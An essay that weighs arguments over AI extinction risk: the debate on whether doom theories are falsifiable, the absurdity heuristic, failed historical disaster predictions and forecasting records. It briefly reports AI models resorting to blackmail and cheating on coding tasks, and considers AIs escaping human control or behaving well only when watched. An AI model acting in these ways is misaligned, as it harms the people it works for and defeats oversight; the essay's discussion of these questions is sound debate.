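Barnett and his co-founders have an obvious interest in concluding that AI is safe to build, since their critics say their work will destroy the world. Dismissing their arguments for that reason would be Bulverism too, so it is better to look at what they argue.

Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis is that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues accept that demanding an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. But they think a credible theory should also predict something about today's systems, and they argue that a theory that makes predictions only about a future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

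Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human kinds of bad behaviour, so the examples suggest that AIs have human drives, not alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, which is the behaviour they say the theory would most naturally predict.

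This is in tension with the title of Barnett and colleagues' paper. If the theory predicts plots and nobody finds any, that is some evidence against it. They object more convincingly to how the theory's defenders respond. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is very weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could say much the same of anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

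If training would make an AI sound friendly whatever its goals were, its friendliness should do little to reassure us, but it also gives us no reason to think its goals are bad. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for that, and they draw one from evolution, which produced creatures with tastes that nobody could have predicted from what it selected for. Barnett and colleagues think this is a poor analogy, because evolution acts only on genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly and so allows much closer control. One reader replied that training adjusts those connections through a simple measure of success and a standard rule for updating them, so developers have less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest. This disagreement is about how AI works, and both sides can argue it without a theory of the other's psychology.

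### The argument over predictions

Barnett had made a shorter version of the charge a year earlier. In May 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced a communications strategy aimed at shutting down the development of advanced AI (MIRI 2024). Barnett responded that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. He thought anyone who could forecast doom with high confidence should be able to forecast some of the events leading up to it.

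Yudkowsky answers this complaint by saying that it can be easier to predict where something will end than how it will get there. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other people in the discussion defended it. No human can predict a top chess program's moves, but we can be certain that it will beat us. We can't say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but we can be almost sure that it will do so within an hour. Barnett objected that the chess example assumes a contest between humanity and a single AI that wants to win, which is much of what he disputes. Another participant pointed out that knowing the end usually means knowing something about the middle. For example, an astronomer who thinks that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the meantime.

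The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own predictions Barnett considered specific enough to test, argued that a theory is unfalsifiable only in comparison with another. If MIRI's theory and a more hopeful one predict the same things until it is too late, the hopeful one is just as untestable, so we can't reject MIRI's theory on that ground alone. That seems right, but it doesn't make the two equally likely. If no evidence can separate them, we have to judge them by how plausible each was to begin with, and Barnett thinks the history of technology makes doom implausible.

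Someone else noticed that MIRI's researchers seemed to have grown more confident over the years. Evidence can properly raise your confidence in a theory only if different evidence would have lowered it. So if the researchers were learning from events, their theory must have made predictions, even if they hadn't stated them. One reply was that people can also learn by reasoning, as mathematicians do.

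When the 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people discuss AI risk, two readers raised further objections. One argued that logical arguments count alongside experiments, and that dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable. When researchers produce such behaviour in weaker systems, the reader added, critics dismiss the experiments as artificial. Another wanted the essay to answer the strongest form of the case, which is that an AI wouldn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. But a third reader defended the essay's choice of target, because Yudkowsky and Soares had presumably put their best current case in the book.

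Warning signs might come late, but anyone who relies on this claim should say roughly how late and what kind of system should show them. Otherwise they can dismiss each new model that behaves well as not yet capable enough, and good behavior will never count against the theory.

### What would count against each claim

The Mechanize essay is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The claim that people underreact to that possibility is separate and depends on different evidence.

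If AIs had many real opportunities to escape human control and consistently didn't take them, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. It would also be strong evidence against their view if researchers could reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings and kept finding harmless ones as systems became more capable. If AIs behaved well only when they believed somebody was watching, that would be evidence for their view.

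Psychologists could test for underreaction without knowing anything about AI. They could give people equally strong evidence for a familiar hazard and an unfamiliar one, and see whether the unfamiliar one worries them less. They could also ask people how likely various unprecedented events are, and compare the answers with how often such events happen. If people overestimated the likelihood as often as they underestimated it, the claim that they generally underreact would be hard to defend. Yudkowsky remarked in his chapter that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet, and that there should be.

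If the claim fits every reaction, nobody can test it. Before he gets to bystander apathy, Yudkowsky lists ten possible reasons why people do nothing about existential risks, from overconfidence to films in which somebody always saves the world. With so many to choose from, a critic can find one for almost anyone who isn't worried. If calm counts as normalcy bias, questions as a search for reassurance, and counterarguments as rationalisation, then the engineer can show that she is unbiased only by agreeing. Her critic should be able to describe what an unbiased person who disagreed with him would be like.

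### Expecting to be more worried later

People can also check themselves for underreaction. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies a simple rule of probability to worry about AI. Your estimate of the risk now should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. If you know that you will be more worried later, you should be more worried now.

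Suppose you put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. You think there is a 70% chance that AIs will be running large companies within a few years, and you would raise your estimate to 20% if you saw this happen. Even if it didn't happen, you expect AI would have improved enough for you to raise your estimate to 10%. The weighted average of these estimates is 17% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10%). Your 5% is inconsistent with your own expectations, because you expect to raise it to at least 10% either way. To be consistent, you would have to either raise it to 17% now or decide that you were wrong about how you would react.

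The rule also works in the other direction, so someone at 50% who expects to lower their estimate later should lower it now. It assumes that your later estimates would be reasonable responses to evidence. If you expect to reach 20% only because everyone around you will be panicking, you have no reason to raise your estimate now. And someone who expects their future estimates to average 5% can consistently stay at 5% today, even if 5% is far too low.

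## What does the record of past predictions show?

A person's estimates can be consistent and still be wrong, so we should also check how people's past predictions turned out. Both sides of the argument about AI appeal to this history. People who are worried about AI cite the experts who dismissed aircraft and nuclear energy, while those who are less worried cite the wars and famines that experts said would end civilisation.

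### Ideas that sounded absurd

Yudkowsky uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd, without examining the case for it. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) he accepts that the heuristic usually works, since very few objects fall upwards. He thinks it misleads people when they could calculate the answer instead. Anyone who knows why most objects fall can work out that a helium balloon will rise. It also misleads them when they let it override indirect evidence, such as the results of studies, or when the world changes too much for their sense of what is normal to apply, which he thinks usually happens over fifty years. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that a human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years.

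Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd would have done better to say "I don't know". Readers objected that he had chosen his examples with hindsight. Radio is famous because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of the absurd ideas that failed. Perpetual motion, for example, sounded absurd two centuries ago and is still impossible.

Another reader defended him by pointing out that calling something absurd is a very confident prediction, so being wrong even a few times badly damages a forecaster's record. Suppose that calling an idea absurd means giving it a 1% chance, and that saying "I don't know" means giving it 50%. We can score each forecaster by multiplying together the probabilities they gave to what happened. If one of ten such ideas came true, the forecaster who called them all absurd would score about 0.009 (0.01 × 0.99⁹), and the one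 who said "I don't know" each time would score about 0.001 (0.5¹⁰). A forecaster who gave each idea a 10% chance would score higher than both.

On this scoring, Yudkowsky's claim is true only if more than about 15% of absurd ideas come true, or more than about 5% if calling an idea absurd means giving it one chance in a million. Nobody has counted, so the claim is unproven. But even a handful of successes means that one in a million is too low, unless people have seriously proposed millions of absurd ideas.

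Scott Alexander asks when it is reasonable to stop at "that's absurd" in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader had complained. Alexander replies that every argument eventually rests on a judgement of this kind. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he investigated that, he would be assuming they have no secret construction technology.

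He suggests arguing only until you reach a point your audience accepts. Mockery was enough for Neom because hardly any of his readers believed in it, but it isn't enough when people disagree. When he was young, he looked for rebuttals to a book of studies that claimed to prove extrasensory perception. He found only jeering, from which he learned nothing about the studies. By this standard, "that's absurd" is no longer an adequate reply to warnings about AI, because eminent researchers are on both sides.

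Alexander admits that he has only a mediocre answer for someone thinking alone. He suggests keeping a record of your predictions. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas too quickly. He also suggests asking why you have heard of the idea at all. You can ignore the suggestion that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, but when the Saudi government plans to spend $500 billion on a building, you have to explain why it would fund a hopeless plan. Alexander's explanation is that the Saudi king is a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict, though he concedes that this is more or less Bulverism. Anyone who finds the idea of extinction by AI absurd similarly has to explain why many of the people who build AI take it seriously.

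An idea can also sound silly because of what people associate it with. When researchers in Cambridge announced a project on existential risk, newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robots from the *Terminator* films. A writer on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, thinks people reject ideas partly because taking them seriously would make them look foolish, and calls this the silliness heuristic. When an idea sounds silly because of films or social status, we learn very little from that about the risk.

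### Disasters that never came

Ben Landau-Taylor makes the sceptics' case well in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. That war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of cobalt bombs, which people feared would make the whole planet lethally radioactive. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor argues that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to do that.

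The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation within about a decade. Four years later, *The Limits to Growth* warned that industry would exhaust its raw materials and poison the world. Food and metals are now more abundant than they were then. In the 1980s some scientists warned of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block out the sun for years. But smoke from the Gulf War's oil fires in 1991 didn't rise as they had predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared much faster than their models implied.

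Landau-Taylor thinks the public has had a strong appetite for stories of catastrophe since the First World War. In his account, experts first work out what would happen in the worst imaginable case, usually correctly. Somebody then writes a vivid scenario set ten or twenty years ahead, and journalists and novelists leave out the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, and nobody admits a mistake. He thinks the error is nearly always the step from "this is possible" to "this will happen soon". He accepts that we should still judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology becomes more destructive over time.

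Many people argue from history less carefully. LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee, according to algon33's *the doomers were right*. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has said people once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world, but there is no sign that any credible expert thought either would kill everyone. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and jolting of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires because the wires had killed people.

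Alexander answers the comparison with coffee in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He points out that anyone can reply with examples of dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To support the argument, the sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has shown this. Even the coffee example is doubtful, because kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help bring about the French Revolution.

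Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, for example, has pointed out that Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Szilard worked out how one could happen, but this shows only that one expert was wrong once.

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, which left older software unable to tell the year 2000 from 1900, and in the 1970s most rich countries required factories to clean up their waste. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people remember such cases as times when the experts were wrong. But prevention doesn't explain every failed prediction. Another reader had expected serious damage from Y2K because about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, yet even those businesses came to little harm.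 And the war Baldwin was talking about did happen, so his prediction could be fairly tested.

Critics also complain that writers on AI safety have themselves raised false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that they have a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. Clear examples are hard to find. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive within five to twenty years, so nobody can call that a false alarm before 2043. Some groups proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless, but they could support such precautions without predicting that the models would cause harm.

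A writer worried about AI asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had already failed. The best candidate was an unconfirmed claim that StopAI, a protest group, had warned of sudden extinction from any model above a threshold that existing models had already passed. The search was weak because most of the people who saw the request were on the writer's side. The lack of confirmed failures is also less impressive than it looks, because Yudkowsky declines to say when superhuman AI will arrive and so can't get the date wrong.

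### How much should failed warnings count?

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a short record. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2), as though we had seen one success and one failure before we started. If all n past warnings failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of being right.

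After 100 failed warnings, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next warning is right. After five, the chance is 1/7, or about 14%. Someone who counts every panic about something new, including coffee and trains, might easily reach 100. Someone who counts only technologies that leading experts in the field thought might kill everyone could struggle to find five. The answer depends mostly on the reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to AI, and the rule provides no way to choose it.

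Landau-Taylor's examples show how hard it is to choose which predictions to count. The five described above (air war, cobalt bombs, famine, exhausted and poisoned industry, and nuclear winter) would give 14%. But nobody has built cobalt bombs or fought a nuclear war large enough to cause nuclear winter, so two of these warnings have never been properly tested. Leaving them out raises the answer to 20%.

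The rule is also crude. With no past cases it gives 50%, so anyone who insists that AI is unlike everything before it gets that figure. The 50% reflects a lack of evidence, as does much of the 14%, so it would be a mistake to treat either as a finding about AI.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than its makers could design a still better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that sixty years without such an explosion should make us more sceptical that a catastrophe is near. Laplace's rule would put the chance of an explosion in the following year at about 1.6%. But this reasoning treats all sixty years as equal tests, and Good's argument applies only once machines are better than people at designing machines. No computer in 1985 came close, so the absence of an explosion that year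 is no evidence against his idea.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

Nobody can look back on a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to do so. If each of ten new technologies had a 50% chance of killing everyone on a planet, about one in 1,000 such planets would survive all ten, and its historians would find ten failed warnings and no successful ones. Historians on a planet where all ten technologies were harmless would find the same record.

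The historians' record still has some value as evidence. If there were also 1,000 safe planets, nearly all the surviving historians would live on safe ones, and a historian who knew only this should bet that her planet was safe. Philosophers disagree about whether we can reason this way about the only planet we know.

Survivorship bias cannot explain the failed warnings of smaller disasters. If Ehrlich's famines had happened, many people would have survived to say he was right, just as people survived to describe the Black Death. Most of the sceptics' best examples are of this kind, and they count in full as evidence that people who predict disaster are often wrong. The sceptics still have to argue that people who predict extinction are no more reliable.

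Humanity's long survival is better evidence about natural dangers, and we can quantify Ord's inference that they pose little risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction each year is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting this long, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the real risk is probably lower than that too.

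Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also test whether survivorship biases the calculation. Any species able to study its own past will find that it survived. But if natural risks were very high, the few survivors able to do so would mostly be species that learned quickly and so had a short past, whereas ours is long. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship less than doubles the limits. The correction becomes large only if it is almost impossible for a species to develop science much faster than we did, which they consider implausible.

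These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure implies that the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times the highest limit on natural risk.

Occasionally we can estimate the risk of a new technology from similar events in nature. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) argues that natural events such as cosmic-ray collisions would trigger disasters of this sort at least 1,000 times as often as particle accelerators. Since such natural disasters happen less than once in a billion years, the yearly risk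 from accelerators is below one in a trillion. There are no similar natural events from which to estimate the risk of AGI. The closest thing to a precedent may be the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, which, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note, probably drove some other human species to extinction.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters of AI have a much shorter record, but it is at least about AI. In his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky cited a survey in which researchers gave AI an even chance of surpassing people at everything within 44 years or within 121, depending on how the question was worded. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had put the questions to 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. Asked when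 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years. (Yudkowsky's figures are a year lower because he counted from 2017.)

A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the predicted date for every job should not have been later than the date for every task, but it was 77 years later. Many of the researchers seem to have had no settled view on the matter. The researchers also expected AI to be writing high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots were doing that by 2023.

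More recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow as well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for 169 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests, mostly of mathematics and general knowledge. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance.

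In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the next round of forecasts, which covered the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94%. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

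Other predictions overestimated the pace of AI progress. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions that had come due by August, and four of them had failed, including one that radiologists would be obsolete. But the site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest.

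The forecasts that were too low are weaker evidence of normalcy bias than they appear, because a single surprise can make dozens of forecasts wrong together. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it would have produced forecasts that were too low even from someone with no bias.

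Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that they did not have a general tendency to expect too little change. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The essayist Freddie deBoer argues in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. The tournament partly supports this, because individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. On a flood plain, the same formula would fail to predict a flood even though it had been right every year before it.

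Underestimating what AI can do is also different from underestimating how dangerous it is. Someone could have predicted every FrontierMath score correctly and still believe that people will keep AI under control. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 thought AI would take decades to surpass people, yet their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so anyone who was calm only because AGI seemed far away now has less reason to be. But faster progress doesn't show whether a very capable AI would harm people, or whether people could stop it.

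The Institute checked whether the participants who did best on the short-term questions had different views about the long-term risks. Every correlation was close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.
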